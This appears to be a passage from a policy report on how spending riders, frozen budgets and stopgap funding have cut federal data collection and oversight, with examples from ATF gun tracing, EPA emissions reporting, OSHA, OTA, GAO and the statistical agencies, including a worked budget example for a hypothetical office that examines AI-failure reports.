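The Ninth Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states, had read the same words differently. Journalists at the Center for Investigative Reporting had asked only for the yearly number of traced guns that had once belonged to police, and the court declined to rehear a ruling that their request fell within the exception for statistics. The courts disagree partly about a 2009 law that requires any later statute blocking information requests to cite the Freedom of Information Act by section, which the current rider does not do. Whether a researcher can get a simple count may therefore depend on where they sue.

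Gun shops have also tried to use the rider to withhold their own sales records in lawsuits. Courts have rejected this, most recently in a case Mexico brought against gun dealers in Arizona, but these rulings help only plaintiffs who already know which shop to sue.

### What GAO found in 2016

Members of Congress who suspected ATF of building a registry asked GAO to check. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) identified 25 ATF data systems related to firearms, 16 of them with information about retail buyers, and examined four in depth. The auditors found the ban on "consolidating" records hard to apply, because read literally it might forbid ATF even to keep closed dealers' records in one building, which another law requires. So GAO asked whether a statute gave ATF a task that needed the records, and whether each system went beyond that task.

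By that test, the image archive and the reports of multiple handgun sales complied. Two other systems had broken the ban in part:

- From 2000 ATF kept the electronic records of eight companies that had closed on a single server at the tracing center. Staff could search them only by serial number, exactly as they had when the companies were in business.
- From 2007 to 2009 ATF investigators inspecting dealers near the Mexican border, mostly pawnshops, noted the serial numbers of used guns of the kinds that drug cartels wanted. The aim was to let a trace go straight to the shop that had last sold the gun. The notes were not supposed to include buyers' names. About 3 percent of the guns, 373 in all, later matched a trace.

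ATF's lawyers ended the border program in 2009, but the bureau did not delete the data from either system until March 2016, during GAO's review.

GAO also found that ATF had not always followed its own privacy rules. A technical defect gave agents access to buyers' information that ATF policy barred them from seeing, and ATF had kept more than 10,000 names in its multiple-sales system past a two-year deadline for deleting them. GAO identified two failures to comply with the rider, neither of which involved searching for gun owners by name. Senator Charles Grassley, one of the members who had requested the review, wrote to ATF that it revealed "numerous instances" of noncompliance. ATF carried out all three of GAO's recommendations, according to GAO's follow-up notes.

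### The fear of a registry

Many gun owners believe that a government list of who owns which guns would lead to confiscation. Gun Owners of America's *ATF's Illegal Gun Registry 101* (2022) argues that ATF already has a partial registry it can search in nearly every way except by name, and that name searches are unavailable only because ATF has switched them off. GAO, however, saw staff reading images page by page, and the limit on name searches comes from a rider rather than ATF's own choice. Still, ATF officials told GAO that they could have reconfigured the server of closed companies' records to search any field, including buyers' details. Ordinary software can also read scanned text now, so storing records as images slows tracing every day but would do little to stop an agency willing to break the law.

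The legal prohibitions on a gun registry matter more than the file format of the records. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) lists four, including a 1986 law against new regulations that set up a registry and a 1993 law against building one from background checks. Congress could loosen the rules on storage and searching without repealing either law.

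A narrower safeguard is to allow searches only by serial number, so that staff must know of a particular gun before they can look up its buyer. ATF permits this for companies in business, and GAO accepted it. The same search on the server holding closed companies' records was unlawful, though it was faster than reading images. The difference is that a company in business holds its own records and can withdraw them whenever it likes, but nobody outside ATF could have withdrawn the ones on ATF's server. Congress could answer that concern by requiring a log of every query and regular outside audits. Audits have worked before. After GAO reported names that were overdue for deletion, ATF deleted them, and by January 2020 it was deleting old names every month.

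ATF can also limit data collection to where the risk is concentrated. It requires the dealers who sold the most guns that police recovered soon after the sale to report basic information about the used guns they buy from the public. Democracy Forward's *Brady v. ATF* (2026), a complaint filed on behalf of a gun control group, says these reports helped trace more than 190,000 crime guns between 2000 and 2021. House Republicans tried to use the fiscal 2026 spending bill to defund the program unless ATF changed its thresholds, according to Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*. The final law omitted that provision.

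Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding trace data about dealers. The trace database contains sensitive details, including the Social Security numbers of people found with a gun and the names of people who were with them, but Baltimore wanted to know about shops, and ATF could have answered without naming any buyers. The House committee that proposed the first Tiahrt Amendment also worried about exposing investigations and endangering officers. If naming a shop would tip off the target of an investigation, ATF could leave that shop out until the case ends.

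### Destroying the records

Canada created a national registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns and later destroyed it. In 2012 Parliament ended the duty to register these guns and ordered the existing records deleted. Quebec wanted the records of its own residents' guns for a provincial registry, but the federal government refused to hand them over. In March 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Quebec, five to four. The majority held that Parliament could lawfully destroy the data and that the principle of cooperation between the two levels of government gave Quebec no right to it. The dissenting judges objected that the provinces had helped build the registry and that Parliament could not disregard their interests when dismantling it.

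Federal officials then deleted the Quebec records too. Quebec opened its own registry in 2018, and owners had to register their guns again. If a future Congress lifted the American ban on consolidation, ATF would still have its images, but a future Canadian parliament that brought back the duty to register could not recover the deleted data.

House Republicans tried and failed again to defund the image archive in the fiscal 2026 bill. In May 2026, ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) proposed destroying closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after the bureau receives them, and letting dealers still in business discard most of theirs after the same period. ATF cited the cost of storage and a wish to "alleviate concerns" that it has a registry. It also argued that old records matter less, because the share of successful traces that used records more than 20 years old fell from about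 27 percent in fiscal 2014 to 11 percent in 2024.

The number of those traces fell much less, from 56,620 to 49,920. The share dropped mainly because ATF completed more than twice as many traces overall. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun control group Everytown, makes the same point and warns that the rule could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. That figure is probably too high, because the rule would count time from when ATF receives a dealer's records, which may be years after the sale. Still, almost all traces of older guns depend on records from closed dealers, probably because dealers in business could discard theirs after 20 years until a 2022 rule made them keep all records.

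### Patterns across cases

ATF can look for patterns among the guns that police recover and trace, and it publishes some of its findings. In 2021, police recovered 32.3 percent of traced guns within a year of their last known sale, up from 19.3 percent in 2017. A short interval can be a sign of trafficking. But a city may not be able to find out which shops sold those guns, and outside researchers have little chance of checking whether ATF is acting on what it knows.

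ATF itself has a harder time connecting guns that police have not yet recovered. Suppose someone buys one handgun at each of five shops in a week, intending to resell them illegally. No dealer has sold two, so none has to file a multiple-sale report. The FBI runs five background checks and deletes the buyer's details within a day each time. If police recover one of the guns a month later, ATF can trace it to the buyer, but the trace won't turn up the other four sales. All five shops have a form with the buyer's name, but ATF has no database where it can look up that name.

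## Riders that remove the duty to report or the power to investigate

ATF's riders limit what the bureau can do with records that gun dealers already keep. Congress can also prevent data from being collected, by excusing some firms from reporting or by keeping inspectors away from them. The agency still publishes figures for the other firms, and readers who don't know about the exemption can mistake these for figures on the whole industry. The damage depends on which firms are missing, and Congress has often excused those that are most dangerous or hardest to observe otherwise.

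### Greenhouse gases from manure

On October 30, 2009, EPA published the greenhouse gas reporting rule that Congress had ordered in the 2008 spending law. Most facilities had to report each year if they emitted at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The rule covered methane and nitrous oxide from stored manure, but EPA expected only about 100 livestock operations to be large enough to report.

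The same day, President Obama signed a spending law with a rider that barred EPA from using money from "this or any other Act" to make anyone report greenhouse gases from manure management systems. The requirement is still in the federal regulations, but EPA's web page about it, *Subpart JJ*, carries a notice that the agency is not implementing it with appropriated funds because Congress has forbidden the spending.

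Congress has kept renewing the ban. It appears in both the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2017, according to NRDC's *2016 Anti-Environmental Budget Riders* (2016), an environmental group's list of clauses it opposes. In a joint comment to EPA, the Center for Biological Diversity (2025) and three other advocacy groups cited the agency's admission that it has never collected the manure data, so the gap goes back to 2010, the program's first reporting year.

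The national total still includes methane from manure, because EPA estimates it from animal numbers and typical emission rates. By EPA's estimates, animal agriculture produced 36.6 percent of the methane from human activity in the United States in 2022, more than any other source. Most of that came from cattle digestion, which the rule never covered, but methane from manure rose 65 percent from 1990 to 2022.

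Anyone can look up what a power plant or refinery emits in EPA's database, but the rider keeps giant dairies and hog farms out of it. An estimate based on averages can't show whether a particular farm has cut its emissions. The advocacy groups cite a report by one of them, Food & Water Watch, on 28 large California dairies that had installed digesters, which are meant to capture methane from manure and turn it into fuel. Satellites and aircraft still detected methane plumes from these dairies. A plume seen on one day is weak evidence of a year's emissions, but annual reports from each dairy would help show whether its emissions had fallen.

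Farm groups objected to the paperwork and feared that reporting would lead to permits and fees. The paperwork argument is weak because the threshold already excluded ordinary farms and EPA let operators calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. The fear of regulation was more serious, but Congress had addressed it in a separate rider against requiring Clean Air Act permits for livestock's greenhouse gases. The reporting ban therefore mainly deprived the public of emissions data.

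EPA has also had trouble measuring other air pollution from livestock, though no rider caused the problem. In 2005 it agreed not to enforce air pollution and disclosure laws against thousands of livestock operations while the industry paid for a study of their emissions. In 2017 the agency's inspector general found that EPA still had no reliable method for estimating those emissions. Oregon's environmental regulators cited the unfinished study as one reason for rejecting a 2022 petition to regulate large dairies. *EPA Pulls the Plug on Regulating Air Pollution From Giant Livestock* (Gustin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that EPA was suspending the effort after more than 20 years.

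### The plan to end most greenhouse gas reporting

The rest of the program is now at risk. In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting for 46 of 47 source categories after the 2024 reporting year. It would also end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it for the rest of the oil and gas industry until 2034. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers report under the program, and EPA estimated that the proposal would save businesses up to $2.4 billion.

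EPA's main legal argument is that no statute requires it to collect this information outside oil and gas. The 2008 law ordered a rule but did not say how long it should last, and an annual spending law does not normally create a lasting duty. The Center for Biological Diversity and its allies reply that the Clean Air Act lets EPA require such reports and that the agency needs them to carry out the act. They have a good case that EPA is allowed to collect the data, but it is harder to show that the law requires it to.

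EPA also says that the program has no material effect on its core mission. But the agency used the reports to compile the national emissions inventory, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) warns that repeal would also hamper states and companies that track emissions. However, 23 state attorneys general (2025) wrote to support the proposal.

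Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the program, but the industry also pressed for weaker methane reporting, according to documents that the National Security Archive, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, traces the dispute to a 2024 revision that required companies to report methane that the old methods missed. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times, while another expected an increase of about 16 percent. Both forecasts imply that the older figures were too low. A company that wants public data to show investors may still prefer the method that gives lower emissions figures.

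EPA has not finalized the repeal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports. It first moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30, 2026, a delay the National Association of Manufacturers had requested (NAM, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*). Environmental groups challenged that delay in a federal appeals court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). In October, EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, explaining that companies could then benefit from any changes it makes for the 2025 reporting year. If the repeal comes first, many companies may never have to file for 2025.

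The proposal would also delete the manure requirement. Congress can now start manure reporting by dropping one clause from a spending bill, but after a repeal, EPA would have to write the rule again.

### Deaths on small farms

Since 1976, Congress has forbidden OSHA to spend money enforcing any rule on a farm that has ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp. The farmer's family members do not count toward the ten. The ban covers every kind of inspection, so OSHA cannot investigate worker deaths on these farms.

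OSHA's other small-employer rider, for firms in safer industries, lets the agency investigate deaths and respond to complaints of imminent danger. Congress could have put the same exceptions in the farm rider, where the need is greater. Agriculture, forestry and fishing together have the highest fatal injury rate of any major sector, about five times the average for all workers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts fatal injuries at work, including those on small farms, from death certificates, news reports and other documents. But the count doesn't show why a tractor overturned or why nobody shut off a machine. An investigator could find that out and warn other farms.

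Data on nonfatal injuries are harder to recover. The bureau's annual survey of employers leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees, so the published injury rate for agriculture covers only larger farms. J. Paul Leigh, an economist at the University of California, Davis, and two colleagues estimated that the survey missed about 78 percent of agricultural injuries and illnesses in 2011. The rider accounts for only part of that gap, since the survey also omits self-employed farmers and some employers fail to report injuries.

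The case for the exemption is that a small family farm has no safety department and a single fine could hurt it badly. OSHA has too few inspectors to visit many small farms anyway, so the exemption may change little day to day. But investigating a death would not burden farms where nobody died, and Congress could have allowed investigations but not fines.

In 2011 OSHA tried to narrow the exemption. Workers can sink into stored grain and suffocate, and researchers at Purdue University had recorded more than 50 such entrapments in 2010, the most they had seen. They relied heavily on news reports because many of the farms had no duty to report. OSHA sent its inspectors a memo saying that storing grain after the harvest was not farming, which would have let them inspect grain bins on small farms. A group of senators protested that this defied Congress, and OSHA withdrew the memo in early 2014.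 The rider remains in force, although states that run their own safety programs can inspect small farms with their own money.

### Injuries to muscles and joints

Lifting, repetitive work and awkward postures cause back injuries, tendinitis and similar conditions, known as musculoskeletal disorders. In the early 1990s, OSHA began work on a standard to prevent them. Employers objected that the science was unsettled and that redesigning jobs could be enormously expensive. From 1995, Congress used a series of riders to stop OSHA from issuing a standard, though not every year.

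Congress also paid for a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in January 2001. The panel found that physical work could cause these disorders and that well-designed changes to jobs could reduce them. It estimated that about a million people a year missed work because of them, at a cost of at least $45 billion.

OSHA had issued its standard two months earlier. In March 2001 Congress overturned it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agrees. Copeland notes that agencies submitted nearly 48,000 rules in the act's first twelve years and Congress cancelled only this one. A cancelled rule is harder to bring back than one delayed by a rider, because the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it.

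OSHA next tried to improve the data. Employers with more than ten workers in most industries keep a log of serious work injuries, with columns that sort them by type. OSHA had planned a separate column for musculoskeletal disorders but dropped it in 2003. It proposed to restore the column in 2010, but Congress barred OSHA from continuing with the proposal in the spending law for fiscal 2012.

OSHA estimated that the change would cost only a few dollars per workplace in the first year. Employers already had to decide whether a sore back came from work and, if the injury was serious enough, record it. The column would have added a box to check. Business groups objected that these decisions are hard, that a separate column would invite mistakes, and that OSHA would use the totals to justify another ergonomics standard. They may have been right about OSHA's intentions, but the totals could also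 have shown that the problem was small or shrinking.

The national figures still included these injuries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that musculoskeletal disorders made up about a third of the cases serious enough to keep people away from work in 2011. Without the column, however, milder cases were harder to count, and a worker or inspector reading an employer's log could not easily tell these injuries from others, such as cuts. OSHA has not restored the column.

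### Fuel economy and tires

Since the 1970s, federal law has required each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average number of miles per gallon. Congress froze these standards through the spending laws for fiscal 1996 through 2001, which forbade NHTSA to prepare, propose or issue a standard different from the existing one. The freeze exempted no company, and carmakers kept reporting their averages. But NHTSA lost the analysis behind a standard, which requires up-to-date information on what technology companies could add, when and at what price.

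The riders still affected fuel economy standards after Congress lifted the ban in December 2001. NHTSA had until April 1, 2002 to set the standard for light trucks of model year 2004. It had no time to gather the information it needed, so it kept the old standard of 20.7 miles per gallon. The first increase applied to 2005 models.

Meanwhile, buyers had moved from cars to minivans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, which had to meet only the lower truck standard. The heaviest of them, above 8,500 pounds when fully loaded, did not count toward any average, so the official averages left out some of the least fuel-efficient vehicles. This exemption was older than the freeze, but the freeze prevented NHTSA from changing it. The agency brought the heavy sport utility vehicles into the program starting with model year 2011.

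Carmakers argued that tougher standards would force them to build smaller cars, in which more people would die. In the last year of the freeze, Congress asked the National Research Council for a study, which found some support for this. Most of the panel concluded that the smaller, lighter vehicles of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, though two members dissented. The panel also found that the country would have been using about 14 percent more gasoline if fuel economy had not improved. Both sides could have used these findings six years earlier, along with the panel's suggested changes to the standards, which could save fuel with less risk.

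The tire grading rider held back a cheaper way to save fuel. When the National Research Council examined tires in 2006, it had to rely largely on manufacturers' measurements. It found that replacement tires generally had higher rolling resistance than those on new cars, because carmakers choose efficient tires to help meet the fuel economy standards. Drivers replacing worn tires had no such incentive. The missing information was therefore about the tires that most needed a label, which made up most of the market.

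Congress ordered a consumer information program for tires in 2007. NHTSA adopted a testing method for the program in 2010 but postponed deciding what buyers would see. The European Union has required a fuel efficiency grade on tire labels since 2012.

### Political spending by companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what publicly traded companies must tell investors. In 2011 a group of law professors asked it to require them to report political spending. More than a million people and organizations sent comments, most of them in favor. The SEC put the subject on its agenda for 2013, then removed it.

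In December 2015 Congress added a rider that stopped the SEC from finalizing, issuing or implementing a rule on political contributions, payments to tax-exempt groups or dues to trade associations. Some Democrats in Congress argued that SEC staff could still prepare a rule, since the text did not forbid planning one. The SEC has not proposed a rule, and Congress has renewed the rider year after year.

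Much corporate political spending is already public. Candidates, parties and political action committees must name their larger donors, and companies that lobby Congress must report what they spend on it. Trade associations and many tax-exempt groups can also spend money on politics but usually don't have to name the companies that fund them. The rider keeps companies' payments to these groups out of SEC filings. A company that gives openly can therefore look more political than a rival that spends far more through a trade association, and outsiders can't correct the comparison.

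The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups oppose a disclosure rule. They say the sums are too small to matter to investors, and that activists would use the reports to organize boycotts and pressure companies into silence. Shareholders have also voted down most proposals asking their companies to disclose this spending, although some have passed. The worry about boycotts is plausible, and whether it outweighs investors' interest in knowing is a political judgment. Outsiders cannot check the claim that the sums are too small without the reports.

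Many large companies now publish some of this information voluntarily, which suggests that collecting it is not very expensive. But each company chooses what to include and can stop at any time, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to publish.

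## Zero funding, frozen budgets and gradual loss of capacity

Congress can also end data work without a rider, by leaving an office out of a spending bill or by giving it the same sum each year while its costs rise. These methods are harder for opponents to point to than a rider, which appears in the text of a law.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology, because members felt outmatched by the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees relied on the testimony of the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. OTA could demand information from any federal agency. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it and could issue subpoenas. OTA laid out policy options but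 did not recommend one.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications by OTA over more than two decades. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in fiscal 1995. Congress capped OTA's staff in most years, at 143 from 1985 onward, and OTA hired contractors for subjects its own employees did not know.

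By early 1995 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and had promised a smaller government. The American Institute of Physics reported that June that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative branch budget (AIP, 1995). Closing OTA would provide about 11 percent of the cut.

Critics also complained about OTA's work. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, so some arrived after Congress had already decided. Conservatives had distrusted OTA since 1984, when it published a study critical of President Reagan's planned missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Heritage also noted that three reviewers had commended the study, but considered them unsympathetic to missile defense.

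The main argument in the House was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the bill, said that OTA did good work but that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same. The House adopted an amendment to move OTA's functions to the research service, but the Senate committee objected that a merger would harm it, and the final law left the transfer out. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, and its funding ended in February 1996.

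For several years, no other body regularly took over OTA's work. Congress asked the National Academies for 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, up from the usual 22 or so, but the number had fallen back by 2001 and 2002. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002. Either these bodies were not doing the same work as OTA, or Congress did not want much of that work.

### Why nobody has revived it

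Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so its provisions for a board, subpoena power and a right to information from agencies remain in the US Code. Congress could restart the office with an appropriation, but it would have to appoint a new board and hire new staff.

Rush Holt, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, introduced bills to reestablish OTA in 2001 and 2003, with 87 and 65 cosponsors. Both died in committee. Holt and then Mark Takano, a California Democrat, tried to add money for OTA to spending bills in 2011, 2014, 2016, 2017 and 2018. Most of these amendments asked for $2.5 million, about a ninth of the old budget. All failed, the 2016 one by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law did not include it.

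The two chambers had to agree for one year to defund the office. Since then, either chamber has been able to keep it closed by doing nothing. A surviving statute helps when both chambers are willing to restore funding. Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, in 1995, and brought it back in 2009 with $1.5 million. But the Conference was much smaller than the office, and its subject was less contentious.

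### GAO as a replacement

GAO's technology assessments began as a pilot project, for which a 2001 committee report allowed up to $500,000. The work was sporadic at first, with no assessments between April 2005 and July 2010. In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and was projected to have 175 in 2025, and it counts 32 assessments since 2019. The team answers some questions from members of Congress within 24 hours, which partly addresses the old complaint about speed.

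GAO has more than replaced OTA's staff, not counting OTA's contractors. Their output is harder to compare. *On the Edge* (AIP, 1995) credits OTA with roughly 50 publications a year, but that count includes short papers as well as full assessments. GAO published six full assessments in 2024. Some critics said that GAO, with its auditing culture, offered Congress too few policy options, but its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11.

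GAO's team is more exposed, legally and financially. As of 2020, it worked from instructions in committee reports and had no statute of its own. Its funding also depends on the same annual bill that Congress used to end OTA. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). Senate appropriators kept it at $811.9 million, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and so did the final law. In May 2026 the House committee again backed a cut, advancing a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026).

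GAO has lost staff even under the level budget. In *Fiscal Year 2027*, its acting head, Brown (2026), asked Congress for 5.9 percent more money but said GAO would still have to shrink to about 10 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. Three years of rising pay and health costs had already used up the increase.

### What a flat $10 million buys

Suppose a public office receives reports of AI failures and spends its entire budget of $10 million a year on staff. GAO's staff spending per full-time post is about $215,000 in fiscal 2025 and $233,000 in its request for fiscal 2027, a rise of roughly 4 percent a year. If a post at the new office initially costs $220,000 and provides 220 working days, a day of staff time costs $1,000. If a proper examination takes ten days, it costs $10,000, and the office can examine 1,000 reports a year.

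It receives exactly 1,000 reports in its first year. After that, the number of reports doubles every year and the cost of a staff post rises 4 percent a year, while the budget stays the same.

| Years after the start | Reports received | Cost per report examined | Reports examined | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 | $10,400 | 962 | 48% |
| 2 | 4,000 | $10,816 | 925 | 23% |
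| 3 | 8,000 | $11,249 | 889 | 11% |
| 4 | 16,000 | $11,699 | 855 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 32,000 | $12,167 | 822 | 2.6% |

Rising pay alone reduces the office's capacity by 18 percent, but the growth in reports reduces the share it can examine far more. Even if Congress had raised the budget every year to match pay, the office would examine only 1,000 of the 32,000 reports, or 3.1 percent. Examining all of them to the original standard would cost $389 million.

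The office could instead review every report briefly, spending about two hours of staff time, worth $312, on each. Software could sort the reports and shorten the work, as Brown expects AI to do for GAO's smaller staff, but here it would have to cut ten days to two hours. A random sample would give reasonable totals but could easily miss a rare and serious failure.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

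The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures employment, prices and workplace injuries. In *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) calculate that the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget bought 20.5 percent less than its fiscal 2009 budget. No single vote caused most of this loss. For fiscal 2026, for example, Congress raised the bureau's budget by 0.6 percent, but prices rose faster, so the budget bought about 2 percent less than the year before. Nine statistical agencies with comparable records lost an average of 19 percent of their purchasing power between fiscal 2009 and 2026.

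Meanwhile, people have become less willing to answer surveys, so each answer costs more to get. The response rate of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, fell from around 90 percent in the early 2010s to a record low of 64 percent in November 2025, one point below its low during the COVID-19 pandemic. Completing 1,000 interviews takes about 1,110 households at the old rate and 1,560 at the new one. The November figure may have been worse because interviews had just resumed after a government shutdown. More money would pay for more visits and larger samples, though it would not make people more willing to answer. The Agriculture Department's statistics agency plans to enlarge the sample for one of its surveys of farmers by about 35 percent, after another had a response rate of only 38 percent in March 2026.

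In April 2025, BLS stopped collecting prices for the Consumer Price Index in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. In the other areas it suspended about 15 percent of the sample on average. Staff fill in a missing price with an estimate based on similar items nearby or, if there are too few, on less similar items or other places. The cruder estimates usually made up about a tenth of all estimates, but by that summer they made up about a third.

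BLS said the cuts had little effect on the national index but could make figures for particular places or products more erratic. The headline inflation rate still came out every month, so most people who used it would not have noticed the cuts.

### Continuing resolutions

When Congress has not finished its annual spending bills by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's rate. The standard terms also forbid agencies to start activities that the previous year's money did not cover. An office given a new duty in July to collect incident reports could therefore enter October unable to spend money on it, unless Congress wrote an exception, called an anomaly, into the stopgap.

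The bar on new work sensibly keeps agencies from committing to projects that the final bill may reject, but delays are now so long that the temporary terms can govern much of the year. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed no regular spending bills and extended the stopgap to the end of the year. The fiscal 2026 bill for several science agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes the federal center that tests AI models, became law on January 23, 2026 (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). That left about eight months of the fiscal year for anything new in the bill, and federal hiring is very slow, as Pierson and colleagues note.

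Congress cleared the current stopgap funding bill on September 1, 2026, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects another one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

Stopgap funding is still better for data than a shutdown. During the shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no consumer prices for October, and it could not collect them afterward. The household survey was not conducted for that month either, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

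### "Up to" and "not less than"

The wording of a spending instruction determines how much choice the agency has. "Up to", like "not to exceed" in a rider, sets a maximum, and an agency can obey it by spending nothing. "Not less than" sets a minimum, so an agency that deliberately spends less has disobeyed the law. The EPA had to spend at least $3.5 million on writing the greenhouse gas reporting rule. GAO carried out its technology pilot even though it had two legal grounds for doing very little: the $500,000 was a maximum, and it appeared only in a committee report.

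If an agency's total budget falls, a floor for one program takes money from the others. A floor also sets a minimum for spending without guaranteeing any result, and it loses value as costs rise. A law giving the AI office in the example "not less than $10 million" every year would leave it examining the same 822 reports.

Often Congress sets neither and gives an agency one lump sum for many purposes. The Indian Health Service used such a lump sum to pay for a program for disabled children, then ended the program. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not review that decision, because Congress had left it to the agency. Congressional committees had discussed the program for years, but no law required the agency to keep it. But lump sums also let an agency move money quickly when a new hazard appears.

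### When the executive withholds the capacity

The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes how staff losses and funding shortfalls have strained the federal statistical system. Congress defunded OTA and caused most of the long decline in BLS's budget, but the administration is mainly responsible for the recent staff losses.

Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, BLS's budget fell by less than 4 percent after inflation, but its staff fell by 20.5 percent, from 2,321 to 1,846. Pierson and colleagues attribute the staff losses across the statistical agencies to the administration's dismissal of new employees, layoffs, buyouts and orders to return to the office. Congress had not ordered any of these cuts, but it also had not set a minimum staff level in law.

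Congress appropriated about $315 million for the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) for fiscal 2025, but the Education Department and the White House budget office agreed to spend $154 million. The final gap may be smaller, because the money remained available until the end of September 2026 and the center's parent institute reportedly spent more in May 2026. The administration also asked Congress to cut the center's budget by 58 percent for fiscal 2026, and Congress refused. The center had about 100 staff before March 2025, when the department dismissed all but three, and it had 12 in July 2026. Of 74 studies and data tools that the American Statistical Association tracks, 25 are inactive, including work on school crime and on teachers.

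Legislatures and agencies sometimes share responsibility for lost data. Congress cut the Bureau of Economic Analysis's budget by 6 percent for fiscal 2026, but the bureau chose which figures to drop. In February it stopped regularly producing figures on the marine economy, tourism, the arts and small business. It also announced that it would stop estimating economic output for US territories. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) notes that House appropriators responded by asking the bureau to explain the decision and estimate what it would cost to produce the figures.

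Losing staff does not always immediately reduce what an agency publishes. The Energy Information Administration lost about a third of its staff in two years. It canceled several reports, but it decided to run its survey of energy use in manufacturing every year instead of every four years, and planned 25 pilot studies, some on data centers. Most statistical agencies have kept to their release schedules. The harm may show up later, when a survey needs redesigning and the people who understood it have left.

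The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress ordered an agency to spend. GAO investigates violations and may sue to have the money released. The act protects less well against staff cuts at an agency funded by a lump sum, because the agency may still spend all the money on something else. Roll Call reported that the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would bar GAO from suing under the act and cut GAO's budget by a quarter.

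## Paying for oversight outside the annual budget vote

A rider or a frozen budget works because the agency has no other source of money. Some regulators are instead funded by fees, transfers from another public body, or assessments, which are compulsory charges on the firms they oversee. This steady funding is meant to let technical staff follow the evidence without fearing next year's spending bill. In 2025 the administration or its allies in Congress targeted four federal bodies funded this way.

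| Body | Who pays | Who decides how much | Annual vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The bureau's director, up to a legal cap | None |
| Office of Financial Research (OFR) | The largest banks | The office's director, in consultation with the Treasury secretary | None |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Listed companies and securities brokers | The board, with the SEC's approval | None |
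| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for drug and device reviews | Manufacturers | Congress, every five years, after FDA negotiates with industry | Needed before FDA can collect or spend the fees |

### The consumer bureau's transfers

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. The bureau examines lenders and takes complaints from the public. Every quarter its director tells the Federal Reserve how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Fed must pay it, up to a yearly cap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) points out that the Fed normally hands its surplus to the Treasury, so a transfer costs the government the same as an appropriation would. But the law keeps the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers,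 and the bureau can save whatever it does not spend.

Congress wrote the cap as a formula:

cap = 12% × the Fed's 2009 operating expenses × growth in state and local government labor costs since fiscal 2013

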